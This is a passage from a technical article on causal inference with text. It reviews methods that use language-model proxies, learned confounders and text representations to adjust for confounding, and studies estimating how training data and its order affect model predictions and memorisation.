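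Adjusting directly for Flan's answer gave a large bias in every setting. Using Flan for both notes also gave more bias than using Flan for one and OLMo for the other. The researchers suggest that Flan relied too heavily on its training and gave similar answers whatever the note contained. But a model whose answers didn't depend on the notes at all would give every patient the same answer, which couldn't create an association across patients. If using one model for both notes fails where it should work in theory, the more likely reason is that the notes were not independent given the confounders.

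Because the researchers had the true diagnoses, they could check this. The odds ratio between W and Z is the odds of W being "yes" when Z is "yes", divided by the odds when Z is "no". Among patients with the same diagnosis and measured confounders, it should be 1:

| Diagnosis | Notes | Odds ratio given the diagnosis: one model | Two models | 95% interval without the diagnosis, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
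| Coronary atherosclerosis | Echocardiogram, radiology | 1.63 | 1.09 | 1.372 to 1.995 |
| Heart failure | Echocardiogram, nursing | 2.07 | 1.16 | 1.152 to 1.376 |
| Coronary atherosclerosis | Radiology, nursing | 2.35 | 1.33 | 2.050 to 2.663 |

The notes did share other information. For example, one patient's lung cancer, which was not a measured confounder, influenced the descriptions in both notes. Flan could respond to such details the same way each time, while OLMo may have responded to different ones.

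OLMo was also less accurate at inferring diagnoses from the text, which would weaken any association. For heart failure, its accuracy was 58.8%, lower than the 65.1% it would have achieved by always answering "no". The method can still use such a proxy, because OLMo's answers only need to be related to the diagnosis.

Simulating the treatment also made the test easier. The simulated treatment and outcome depended only on the diagnosis, age and sex, so nothing else in the notes could affect them. In a real hospital, a note might mention shortness of breath, which could influence both the choice of drug and how the clot heals. Chen and colleagues cite this as a reason why symptoms recorded in tables make poor proxies, but the same problem arises when a model reads about those symptoms in a note.

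### The odds-ratio check

An analyst who lacks the diagnoses can only compute the odds ratio without them, as in the last column above. If W and Z both carry information about the confounder, this ratio should exceed 1. If it is very large, the proxies probably share something else as well. The analyst therefore continues only if the whole 95% interval lies between 1 and an upper limit chosen from knowledge of the subject. Chen and colleagues used a limit of 2.

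Of 16 combinations of diagnosis, notes and models, only the first two in the table passed, both with two models. Their estimates had low bias, and their intervals contained the true effect. Hypertension failed with both one model and two. With two models, the answers were right only 49% and 52% of the time, so the proxies carried almost no information. No combination passed for atrial fibrillation, the condition in the motivating example.

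Two successes are weak evidence that estimates that pass the check are reliable. The atherosclerosis interval ended at 1.995, so it would have failed the check if the limit had been 1.9. For heart failure, the odds ratio was still 1.16 after accounting for the diagnosis, so much of the association between the proxies probably came from something else.

The limit is hard to set. In the routing example, two valid proxies that each identify difficulty correctly 80% of the time have an odds ratio of about 4.5 with each other, so a limit of 2 would reject them.

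Invalid proxies can also pass the check. Suppose two proxies are each right on 60% of tasks, and both are right on 38% instead of the 36% expected if their errors were independent. The odds ratio is then 1.62, which passes with enough data. The bridge equation gives 0.79 for model A and 0.70 for model B, but the true rates are 0.70 and 0.775. Two valid proxies that were each right on 67% of tasks would have the same odds ratio, so the check can't distinguish shared errors from greater accuracy. It also can't detect whether W depends on the treatment or Z depends on the outcome.

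### Do language models make the same mistakes?

A second model helps only if it responds differently from the first to whatever the notes share. There is now considerable evidence that language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

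In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

In both studies the models answered identical questions, which corresponds to the pitfall of reading one note twice. Chen and colleagues' models read different notes, so these figures don't show how correlated those models' errors would be. With yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers are also always the same, so the relevant measure is how often both models are wrong about the same patient, compared with how often they would be if their errors were independent.

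Still, the findings give reason to doubt that a second model offers much protection. If both notes mention a drug that doctors often prescribe for atrial fibrillation, two models trained on similar text may both answer "yes", even if the patient takes it for something else. Better models would make the proxies more informative, but their remaining errors might overlap more. Researchers could measure this overlap by repeating the MIMIC-III test with pairs of current models and computing the odds ratio given the true diagnosis.

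### Learning a substitute confounder

A statistical model can also infer the hidden variable from patterns in the data. Louizos, Shalit and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models*, did this with a variational autoencoder, in which one neural network compresses each record into a few hidden numbers and others reconstruct the record from them. In their version, CEVAE, the hidden numbers generate the proxies and the treatment, and the hidden numbers and the treatment together generate the outcome. The analyst then adjusts for the hidden numbers as if they were the confounder.

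The method is appealing because researchers don't have to specify in advance whether the confounder is a category, a quantity or several things at once. Louizos and colleagues prove that it gives the right effect if it recovers the joint distribution of the confounder and the observed variables. Meeting that condition is nearly the whole problem, and they acknowledge that little theory shows when an autoencoder does. *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (Lu, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) nevertheless cites Louizos and colleagues as having proved that the distribution can be recovered, and builds on that claim.

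*A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (Rissanen and Marttinen, 2021) tested whether CEVAE's estimates approach the true effect as the data grow. They did when all relationships were linear and all variables were normally distributed. When the variables were binary, CEVAE with its usual normally distributed hidden variable converged on the wrong effect, while estimates from Miao and colleagues' matrix formula kept improving. When a simplified linear version of CEVAE had an unnecessary second hidden dimension, some runs fitted the data as well as a correct model but gave the wrong effect.

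They also found that when the proxies contained a lot of irrelevant variation, a model with one hidden dimension mostly learned the noise and needed a second to capture the confounder. Proxies that repeat each other can also lead the model to adjust for the proxies directly and ignore the confounder. Both findings matter for text such as clinical notes, which contain plenty of irrelevant detail and passages that staff often copy from one note to the next.

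### The dispute over multiple causes

Wang and Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, proposed inferring a substitute confounder from the treatments alone when there are many of them. Their example is a film producer who wants to know how much each actor adds to revenue. Genre is a hidden confounder, since it affects both casting and revenue, but it also leaves a trace in which actors appear together. Their *deconfounder* has three steps:

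1. Fit a model with a hidden variable for each film, such that the actors' appearances are independent once that variable is known.
2. Estimate the hidden variable for each film from its cast.
3. Adjust for the estimate.

The method assumes that no hidden confounder affects only one actor. The researchers argued that this is weaker than the usual assumption of no hidden confounders, and that an analyst can check how well the first step fits the data.

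The cast has to serve as both the treatment and the measurement of genre. D'Amour (2019) explains in *Comment* why this fails whether the measurement is noisy or perfect.

Suppose a film's cast is only a noisy guide to its genre. All films are either action films or comedies, and 20% are action films. Among films with a particular cast, half are action films and half are hits. If the hits are the action films, giving every film this cast would make 20% of them hits. If the hits are the comedies, the figure would be 80%. The data on casts and revenue are the same in both cases, so the analyst can't tell which is true, even knowing precisely how genre relates to casting.

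If the cast reveals the genre perfectly, no comedy has an action film's cast. Overlap therefore fails, and there are no data on how such a comedy would perform.

*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* proves that, without assumptions about the form of the outcome model, the effects are identified only when there is no confounding. In one of its linear examples, the data are consistent with effects of the wrong sign and with effects nearly twice the true size. Adding treatments does not necessarily narrow this range.

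Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, challenged the central inference with a small example. In film terms, suppose half of all scripts are good. Good scripts get exactly one of two actors, and bad scripts get both or neither, with the two options equally likely in each case. The two actors' appearances are independent, so there is no correlation between them for a hidden variable to explain. Each actor also appears equally often in good and bad scripts. But the two casting decisions together reveal whether the script is good, so the confounding remains.

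In *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, Wang and Blei (2020) replied that the counterexamples violate the method's assumptions, which they restated. The substitute must now be a function of the treatments, and the hidden variable it recovers must remove the confounding for all the treatments jointly. They conceded that one counterexample had satisfied the original version of an assumption.

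Ogburn and colleagues agreed that the new assumptions are enough to control confounding, but pointed out that these assumptions create a problem for the original theorems. If genre is a function of the cast, the theorems require the average revenue of films that pair one cast with another cast's genre, and no such films can exist. Wang and Blei acknowledged this failure of overlap and said that their theorems rely on further technical assumptions. In an earlier reply, *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019), they had also agreed that the method works by making the hidden confounder effectively observed.

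The critics were right that a well-fitting model of the treatments is not enough in general, but a narrower claim holds. If some actors' appearances reveal the genre, an analyst can use them to measure it and then estimate the effects of other actors, provided that overlap holds for those other actors. *Multiple Causes* (2019) develops a similar idea, using some causes as proxies to identify the effects of others, as in proximal inference.

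### Having a language model fill in the confounder

*Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) proposes ProCI, a method that can run on a table alone. It uses a language model to identify a plausible missing confounder from the table's variables, such as a criminal record in a study of job training. The model chooses a type of distribution for the confounder and sets its parameters for each person based on their measured characteristics, treatment and outcome. ProCI then draws a value for each person and adds it to the table. It repeats the process with new confounders until a statistical test detects no remaining confounding.

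Chen and colleagues use models to extract information about the patient from notes that the table lacks. ProCI's added column contains only information already in the row, the language model's general priors and random noise, so it can't show which trainees actually have a criminal record.

Using the outcome to fill in the column can also create bias. In the paper's illustration, the model infers high income from timely surgery and a good recovery, and low income from a lack of treatment or a poor outcome. Suppose doctors assign surgery at random, it has no effect, and half of all patients recover. If the model assigns high income to everyone who had surgery and recovered, and low income to everyone else, then among patients labeled low-income, nobody recovers after surgery and half recover without it. Adjusting for this column makes the surgery look harmful even though it has no effect.

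Statisticians sometimes use outcomes to fill in missing values, which is legitimate only if they have the right model of how the confounder, treatment and outcome are related. That model includes the effect they want to estimate. ProCI therefore assumes that the language model already contains a roughly correct estimate of that effect.

The test for remaining confounding doesn't resolve this. It requires each person's outcome under both treatments, so the language model fills in the missing one. Passing the test shows that the model's guesses about outcomes are consistent with its guesses about confounders. The paper proves that the test works in large samples, but the proof assumes that the guesses behave increasingly like the true values.

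ProCI's results are mixed, although the paper says it consistently improves estimates. On held-out data from a job-training study, one standard estimator had an error of 0.147 in the average effect on the trainees. Adding confounders from DeepSeek-R1 reduced the error to 0.066, but adding confounders from GPT-4o increased it to 0.322. The paper also reports that the added columns are more closely related to treatment and outcome than random columns are, which is expected because their values were generated from the treatment and outcome. The job-training data are a well-known benchmark, so the study's results may have been in the models' training data.

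The names the model suggests are more useful than the values. For the job-training study, DeepSeek-R1 proposed access to childcare, criminal record and employment history. An analyst could try to measure these, look for evidence of them in case notes, or use a sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong their influence would have to be to change the conclusion.

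## Adjusting for text that contains the treatment

In the stroke example, the notes revealed a hidden confounder and the treatment was recorded elsewhere, but sometimes the text contains the treatment too. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US government agency, forwards customers' complaints to financial companies and records how long they take to reply. Suppose we want to know whether politeness in a complaint makes a reply within 15 days more likely. People who have lost money to fraud may write less politely than people asking about a fee, and fraud cases may take longer whatever their tone. If so, the subject of the complaint is a confounder, and its length and clarity may be too.

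All of this is in the text, so one could adjust for a *representation* of the whole complaint, a list of numbers that a language model computes from it. But the text also contains the words that make the complaint polite, such as "please" and "thank you". A complaint with exactly the same wording could not have been impolite, so overlap fails.

### How the weights explode

*Inverse probability weighting* is a common way to adjust. The analyst estimates each complaint's *propensity score* p, the probability that a complaint with its features is polite. The analyst then weights polite complaints by 1/p and impolite ones by 1/(1 − p), so that kinds of complaint that are rare in one group count for more in that group.

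| p | Weight if polite | Weight if impolite | Average squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.11 | 11.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.01 | 101 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.001 | 1,001 |

If 50 of 100 complaints about fees are polite, and one of 100 about fraud is, the 50 polite fee complaints have a total weight of 100, and so does the one polite fraud complaint. If 80% of the polite fee complaints got a timely reply, the estimated rate of timely replies under politeness is 90% if the polite fraud complaint also got one and 40% if it didn't.

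If the representation predicts politeness perfectly, p is 1 for every polite complaint and 0 for every impolite one. All the weights are then 1, so the estimate looks stable but is just the raw difference between the groups, without any adjustment.

### Representations that predict the treatment

Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, studied an easier case, in which the text is only a confounder. They asked whether including a theorem makes a conference more likely to accept a paper. A paper's subject affects both whether it includes a theorem and whether it is accepted, and the abstract shows what the subject is.

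Veitch and colleagues estimate the average effect among papers that have theorems, assuming that the abstract contains all the confounding information. They train BERT to predict the treatment, the outcome and missing words, all from one representation. They then put the predicted outcomes and propensity scores into a standard formula. They prove that the representation needs to keep only information that predicts both treatment and outcome, since a confounder must affect both.

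When the text is a mediator, the same formula gives a direct effect, such as the effect of a label showing the author's gender on a Reddit post's score. Unlike the natural direct effect (NDE), this effect holds the text fixed as treated authors would write it.

The method still needs overlap, which is plausible here because readers can rarely tell for certain from an abstract whether the paper has a theorem. When the treatment is politeness, the same training would reward the model for encoding the treatment itself.

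### The writer's intent and the reader's perception

"The effect of politeness" could mean the effect of telling customers to write politely, or the effect of changing whether the company's staff perceive a complaint as polite. In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) aim to estimate the first effect. They prove that it equals the second if readers always perceive the intended tone, the text contains all the confounding, and the other things readers perceive do not determine politeness. A complaint meant politely but read as sarcastic would violate the first condition.

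Analysts usually can't observe the writer's intent or the reader's perception, so they use a label from a classifier or word list. This label is a proxy for the treatment, and errors in it do less harm than errors in a proxy for a confounder. Suppose 10% of the complaints labeled polite and 10% of those labeled impolite are mislabeled, and the error rate doesn't depend on the rest of the text. A true effect of 10 points then shrinks to 8. The estimate keeps the correct sign as long as the labels are better than chance and politeness doesn't help some complaints while hurting others. Both results require adjusting for the confounding text.

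The TextCause estimator first uses a classifier to find treated texts that the word list missed. It then trains a small version of BERT to predict the outcome with and without the treatment, and averages the difference. It doesn't use propensity scores, so it can't produce extreme weights, but it has to extrapolate to predict what outcome a polite complaint would have had if it had been impolite.

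On simulated sales based on Amazon reviews, TextCause was off by an average of 0.37 percentage points, compared with 3.58 for no adjustment. In a harder simulation, the true effect was −15.0 points, and adjusting only for the product type gave an estimate of +6.3. TextCause's estimate of +0.5 was closer, but an analyst relying on it would still have mistaken a large negative effect for no effect.

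### Reducing each text to two predictions

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, divide the text into parts that depend only on the treatment, only on other properties, or on both. They estimate a *controlled direct effect*, the effect of changing the part that depends only on the treatment while keeping the other parts as they are in treated texts. They assume that these other parts do not determine the treatment.

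The analyst doesn't have to find these parts. A language model predicts two outcomes for each text, one with the treatment and one without, and the adjustment uses only those two numbers. Suppose one of two complaints about the same mortgage fee is polite, and the model gives each a 70% chance of a timely reply if polite and 60% if not. You can't tell from these numbers which complaint is the polite one.

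Gui and Veitch estimate propensity scores from the two predicted outcomes, then combine the scores and predictions in a *doubly robust* estimator, whose bias depends on the product of the outcome and propensity models' errors. The outcome model's error then only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), instead of n^(−1/2), as the number of texts n grows. With 10,000 texts, these rates correspond to errors of 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

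In Gui and Veitch's simulations, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect 57% to 87% of the time, compared with 0% to 2% for intervals from an outcome-only method like TextCause. Their intervals are still too narrow, which they attribute to imperfect outcome predictions.

The two predictions may also still reveal the treatment. The data contain no impolite version of a polite complaint, so researchers cannot directly check the model's prediction for that version. If the model makes systematically different errors on polite and impolite texts, those errors can reveal whether a text is polite.

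### Isolated effects and the cost of a richer representation

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, define an *isolated effect* as the effect of one attribute averaged over a chosen distribution of the rest of the text, which is the same for texts with and without the attribute. They assume that the rest of the text contains all the confounding and that overlap holds given the rest of the text. Their estimator is doubly robust.

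Any representation leaves something out, so they also bound the resulting bias:

```
|bias| ≤ σ ν C_Y C_D
robustness value = |estimated effect| / (σ ν)
```

Here σ² is the outcome model's mean squared error, and ν² is the average squared weight, as in the last column of the table above. The analyst chooses C_Y and C_D, which measure how much the omitted information would improve the outcome model and the weights. The robustness value is the smallest product of C_Y and C_D at which the bias could account for the whole estimate.

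Suppose the estimated effect is 0.10, σ² is 0.20 and every propensity score is 0.5. The robustness value is then 0.11. A richer representation might cut σ² to 0.16 but push every propensity score to 0.1 or 0.9, which lowers the robustness value to 0.075. The richer representation also leaves less out, so C_Y and C_D may be smaller. It is better only if this reduction outweighs the drop in the robustness value.

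Using Amazon reviews with simulated helpfulness votes, Lin and colleagues increased the number of word categories in the representation from two to nine. Overlap worsened, but the outcome model improved enough to outweigh this, and the estimates moved towards the true effect.

They also compared two weight-loss drugs using Reddit posts, with a clinical trial as the benchmark. One high-dimensional representation, from MPNet, had far worse overlap than any other. Two others of the same size had much better overlap, so the number of dimensions doesn't fully explain the problem. Compressing MPNet's representation to 200 dimensions improved overlap with little loss in prediction, and moved the estimate inside the trial's confidence interval. But every method's confidence interval included both zero and the trial result, so the comparison can't establish which representation was best.

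### Using the generating model's own representation

Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, start from an experiment in which a language model writes political candidates' biographies, or repeats existing ones word for word, and researchers randomly assign them to readers. The estimand is the average effect of one feature, such as military experience, with the biography's other features held fixed.

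Because an open model generated the text, researchers can represent the text with the activations that produced it instead of training another model. Imai and Nakamura use the last token's 4,096 activations in Llama 3 8B. These determine the text, and therefore the treatment, so adjusting for them directly would eliminate overlap.

They instead train a small network to compress the activations into a summary that predicts readers' ratings with and without the treatment. They call this summary a deconfounder, though it is unrelated to Wang and Blei's method of that name. They then hold the summary fixed and estimate propensity scores from it.

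Training the summary to predict the treatment as well, as Veitch and colleagues do, would push it to keep everything in the activations that predicts military experience. Because the activations can predict military experience perfectly, successful training would drive the propensity scores to 0 and 1. Without that objective, training does not push the summary to keep words that affect ratings only by signalling military experience.

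This works only if the treatment and the confounding features are *separable*. The confounding features must not determine the treatment, and changing the treatment must not change them. A writer could add military service to a biography without changing the candidate's education. It is harder to make an angry complaint polite without reducing the anger, so separability would be doubtful if anger also affects the reply.

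In simulations with 4,000 biographies, the method's 95% intervals contained the true effect close to 95% of the time when the features were separable. When the treatment and a confounder were topics that shared many of the same words, every method failed, including this one. Its propensity scores for untreated texts then clustered near zero, which an analyst could take as a warning.

Imai and Nakamura also reanalysed 5,291 real ratings of biographies on a scale from 0 to 100. Only 362 were of candidates with military experience.

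| Method | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and Nakamura | 4.9 | 1.9 to 8.6 |
| BERT, outcome predictions only | −4.3 | −4.3 to −4.2 |
| BERT, doubly robust | 45.7 | 33.7 to 57.7 |

Nobody knows the true effect, but an estimate of 45.7 points for mentioning military service is not believable. With the BERT methods, all 5,291 propensity scores were below 0.01 or above 0.99.

The random assignment matters too. Companies don't receive complaints at random, so anyone using this method on the complaints would also have to assume there are no confounders outside the text and the recorded variables.

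### The confounder trap

In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) show how to detect the overlap failure and propose removing its cause before training. They aim to estimate the average effect of the treatment words with the other features of the text held fixed.

The diagnosis uses R, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the treatment from the representation. Even the best classifier has at least a 10% chance of error on a text with a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9, so the share of such texts is at most R/0.1. If a classifier gets 99% of new texts right, R is at most 0.01, and no more than 10% of texts can be in that range.

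If a text representation predicts the treatment with a lower error rate than the true confounders would allow, it has encoded the treatment itself, and if the error rate is higher, it has missed some confounding. Researchers don't observe the true confounders, so they don't know what error rate to compare against.

The remedy, *masking*, applies most directly when specific words define the treatment. If the treatment is sentiment, the analyst deletes "loved" and "hated" from reviews before learning a representation. This leaves "I this book" and "I this movie", so the analyst can still adjust for product type. Neubrander and colleagues prove that if the remaining text predicts the treatment only through the confounders, adjusting for that text gives at least as much overlap as adjusting for the confounders themselves. For example, if between 20% and 80% of reviews are positive for every combination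 of confounders, all propensity scores given the remaining text are also between 0.2 and 0.8.

A study of 1,000 simulations compared masking with *concept erasure*, which edits the finished representation so that no linear classifier can predict the treatment from it. The erasure method was LEACE. A topic model represented each document by how much it drew on each topic. The true effect was 0.5, and the estimate without adjustment was too high by 0.110.

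| | Full text | Treatment words deleted | Treatment erased with LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents with p outside 0.1 to 0.9 | 99.98% | 1.7% | 0.02% |
| Bias, weighting | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.110 |
| Bias, outcome predictions | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.110 |
| Bias, doubly robust | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.110 |

Erasing the treatment with LEACE gave nearly perfect overlap but did not adjust for confounding. A linear model adjusts for confounding by using differences between the average features of the treated and untreated groups, and LEACE removes those differences. Confounders predict the treatment by definition, so a method that removes everything predictive of the treatment also removes the confounders.

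Deleting the words would destroy the sentence structure that language models rely on, so for these models the researchers replace the words with blanks. The number of blanks could reveal the treatment, so they train on the blanked text but compute the final estimate from the original. They also penalise propensity scores below 0.1 or above 0.9.

They tested this on Amazon reviews of about 13,500 products, with simulated outcomes. These are the typical errors (root mean squared) over 100 simulations:

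| Outcome and confounding | No adjustment | TextCause | Gui and Veitch, best version | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, weak | 0.152 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.062 |
| Yes or no, strong | 0.235 | 0.238 | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| Continuous, weak | 0.606 | 0.524 | 0.157 | 0.140 |
| Continuous, strong | 1.060 | 0.783 | 0.205 | 0.210 |

TextCause did little better than no adjustment. Neubrander and colleagues attribute this to its training, which doesn't include predicting the treatment from the representation and so makes the representation less likely to keep the confounders. Gui and Veitch's method does include this prediction task, and only 2% to 6% of its propensity scores were between 0.1 and 0.9.

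Masking has a clear advantage for yes-or-no outcomes, though an error of 0.107 is still nearly 11 percentage points. For continuous outcomes with weak confounding, random noise alone in the simulated outcomes produced a typical error of 0.151, so the gap between 0.140 and 0.157 means little.

The test also favoured masking somewhat. The researchers extracted the simulated confounders from the masked text, so masking could not have removed them. In real complaints, a word that signals politeness might also reflect the writer's education, and masking the word would remove that information. The researchers also replaced Gui and Veitch's recommended propensity model with a random forest, which can easily produce scores of exactly 0 or 1.

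With masking, 87% to 98% of propensity scores were in the target range, partly because of the penalty. Without the penalty, the share fell to between 16% and 27%, but the errors were generally similar. For yes-or-no outcomes with strong confounding, the error fell from 0.107 to 0.071. About 87% of the products had positive reviews, so the correct propensity score may well be above 0.9 for many of them. Like the erasure result, this is a reason not to judge an adjustment by overlap alone.

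### What the complaints show

Three of these studies analysed complaints from the same database. The effects are in percentage points on the chance of a timely reply:

| Study | Treatment | No adjustment | Adjusted for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pryzant and colleagues | Politeness | +3.0 | +10.3 |
| Gui and Veitch | Politeness | −3.8 | +20.0 |
| Neubrander and colleagues | Hedging instead of confidence | −3.3 | −0.6 |

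The third study's interval, from −3.5 to +2.3, includes zero. It concerns a different treatment, so it doesn't contradict the others.

The two politeness studies are harder to reconcile. Gui and Veitch say they followed the same procedure as Pryzant and colleagues, but even the unadjusted differences have opposite signs, and adjusting for text can't explain that. Neubrander and colleagues report that the published TextCause code subtracts the treated outcome from the untreated one. If Pryzant and colleagues used that order, their unadjusted difference of +3.0 should be −3.0, which is close to Gui and Veitch's. But their adjusted estimate of +10.3 would also become −10.3, and the two studies' adjusted estimates would then have opposite signs. The TextCause simulations have the correct sign, so it is unclear whether the error affected the published results.

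Pryzant and colleagues paired each late reply with a timely reply to a similar complaint, so late replies are about as common as timely ones in the sample, whatever their real frequency. Even a correct estimate from these data would therefore not show how many percentage points politeness adds to a customer's actual chance of a timely reply.

### Changing the text instead

A representation has to be rich enough to capture the confounders, but not so rich that it reveals the treatment. Researchers can avoid some of this conflict by controlling how the texts differ. According to Neubrander and colleagues, *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025) does this by selecting or constructing texts so that the treatment is plausibly unrelated to the other features. This is difficult with complaints people have already written.

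A language model can also rewrite each text, for example to make a complaint angrier while keeping everything else the same. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) uses this approach, which works even when the data contain no treated texts. However, the rewritten complaint was never sent to a company, so the analyst still has to predict the outcome.

The rewriting may also change more than intended. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to steer a model and vary a chosen feature of its text. They find that simple estimates of the feature's effect are still substantially biased because the text mixes the treatment with other features. They add a statistical correction to remove this overlap.

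## Estimating what training data did to a model

Researchers can easily rewrite a complaint, but they can rarely afford to rewrite a language model's training text and train the model again. They usually have one finished model, its training text and perhaps some *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training.

With only these, the natural approach is to compare facts that appear often in the text with facts that appear rarely, but the two groups differ in many ways besides frequency. The fact that Paris is the capital of France appears very often in the training text, but it also appears in many different wordings and next to related facts, and Paris and France come up in many other contexts. If a model knows this capital but not that of an obscure province, repetition is only one possible reason.

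### Word counts and factual answers

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to solve this problem with back-door adjustment in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. They gave BERT and similar models sentences with a gap, such as "Barack Obama was born in ___", and asked whether simple word counts in the training text caused the answers. For example, a model might answer "Chicago" because Chicago appears in more sentences with Obama than any other place does, whatever those sentences say.

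They drew a causal graph by hand. In simplified form, where the subject is Obama and the object is the place, it is:

```
fact → how often subject and object share a sentence
fact, that count and wording → sentences → training text → model → answer
fact and wording → prompt → answer
```

They then tested three hypotheses about what a model relies on. The effects below are in percentage points on the chance that the model's answer is the object in question:

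| Hypothesis | Treatment | Adjusted for | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The training text contains this exact sentence | Wording, fact, subject-object count | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Pattern and object | This object appears most often with this wording | Whether the exact sentence appears | 12.4 | 16.6 |
| Subject and object | This object appears most often with this subject | Subject-object count, in five bands | 18.5 | 5.8 |

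The subject-object effect averaged 17.8 points over 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The effect varied much more by type of fact, from about zero for people's occupations to 57.7 points for the manufacturers of products.

The browser Safari, for example, appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. The method pairs the most frequent object with the runner-up, using the same prompt for both. If the model completes "Safari is a product of ___" with "Apple", Apple scores 1 and Google scores 0. The estimated effect is therefore roughly how much more often the model outputs the top object than the runner-up, and it doesn't draw on any model trained on text in which Safari appears more often with Google than with Apple.

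In many of the prompts, such as "Safari was sold to ___", the usual fact is not the answer, so naming the most frequent object would suggest that the model was ignoring the wording. As a check, Elazar and colleagues scored an imaginary model that always answers correctly, and its subject-object effect was only 0.2. This is a little surprising, because the most frequent object is often the right one, and the paper explains the low score only by referring to the experimental design. Untrained models also scored close to zero. This rules out some flaws in the prompts but not confounding in the training text, because an untrained model has learned nothing from any text.

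Several hidden confounders could overturn the result. The most obvious is how plainly the training text states the fact. Sentences like "Apple makes Safari" raise the count and also teach the fact. A model that learned from those sentences and copes badly with odd prompts might answer "Apple" to both questions without relying on the count. An object's general fame could have a similar effect, as could associations with names, such as the link between Italian names and Rome.

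The measured variables also miss some relevant differences. The top band of the subject-object count includes everything above 1,000, so Paris and France (31,535 shared sentences) fall in the same band as Paris and Germany (3,042). For exact match, the paired sentences state the same fact in different words, and one wording may be more natural than the other. "Edmonton is the capital city of Alberta" is more natural than "Alberta, which has the capital city Edmonton", and natural wording could make a sentence both more likely to appear in the training data and easier to complete.

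Elazar and colleagues call unobserved confounding the Achilles heel of such studies and leave sensitivity analysis to future work. The γ × δ formula from the routing example gives a rough version. Suppose the share of objects for which the text states the relevant fact outright is 60 percentage points higher among the top objects than among the runners-up, and such a statement raises the model's chance of naming an object by 31 points. These statements would then account for 0.6 × 0.31, or about 18.6 points, which is the whole effect in BERT-base. Neither figure seems far-fetched.

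### Memorisation and the order of the data

Hidden confounding is less of a worry when a model sees its training data in random order. Developers usually shuffle the text and feed it to the model in batches, so whether a passage comes early or late is random. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used this to estimate memorisation, which they define as how much training on a passage changes the model's ability to predict it.

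Their method, *difference-in-differences*, compares how much the model improves on a batch with how much it improves on held-out text over the same period. With made-up log-probabilities, where higher is better:

| | Checkpoint before the batch | Checkpoint after the batch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the batch | −50 | −44 | +6 |
| Held-out text | −47 | −45 | +2 |

The model was getting better at all text, so it would have gained 2 of the 6 points without training on the batch, and the estimated memorisation is 4 points. Comparing the two groups only at the later checkpoint would give an estimate of 1 point, because the batch was harder to predict from the start.

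The main identifying assumption, *parallel trends*, is that without training on the batch, the model's average score on it would have changed by as much as its average score on the held-out text. The assumption allows the two scores to start at different levels, which they may do because developers sometimes remove duplicates only from the training text. It would fail if, for example, the held-out text contained far more code and the model was improving fastest at code. The method also assumes *no anticipation*, meaning that a batch has no effect before the model trains on it, which is hard to violate here.

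Lesci and colleagues applied this to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The developers had released a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so the researchers treated each run of 1,000 batches as a single group. They found that:

- larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation;
- memorisation right after training was stronger earlier in the run, and it followed the learning rate, which sets the size of each update;
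- by the end of the first pass through the data, memorisation of many groups was no longer statistically detectable, and the last groups were the best remembered;
- the pattern in a 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern in the 12-billion one.

Lesci and colleagues suggest that developers place text early in training if they don't want the model to memorise it. An earlier analysis of Pythia found that order made no difference. Lesci and colleagues think the two results may disagree because the studies used different measures and statistical methods.

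Each estimate is an average over the text that one model saw at one stage of training. If the training data was shuffled randomly, the estimate also applies to similar text that could have appeared at that stage. It doesn't apply to individual passages. The researchers sampled only 100 passages from each group, so the model could have memorised someone's phone number even if the average is near zero. A statistically insignificant estimate from a sample that small is also weak evidence that the model has forgotten everything in the group.

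### Tokenisation and the vocabulary cut-off

Another opportunity comes from the *tokeniser*, the program that splits text into tokens. A common type builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces, and stops when the vocabulary reaches a size chosen in advance, such as 32,000. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model receives it as one token. Otherwise, it might receive "he" and "llo". An ideal model would give the word the same probability either way.

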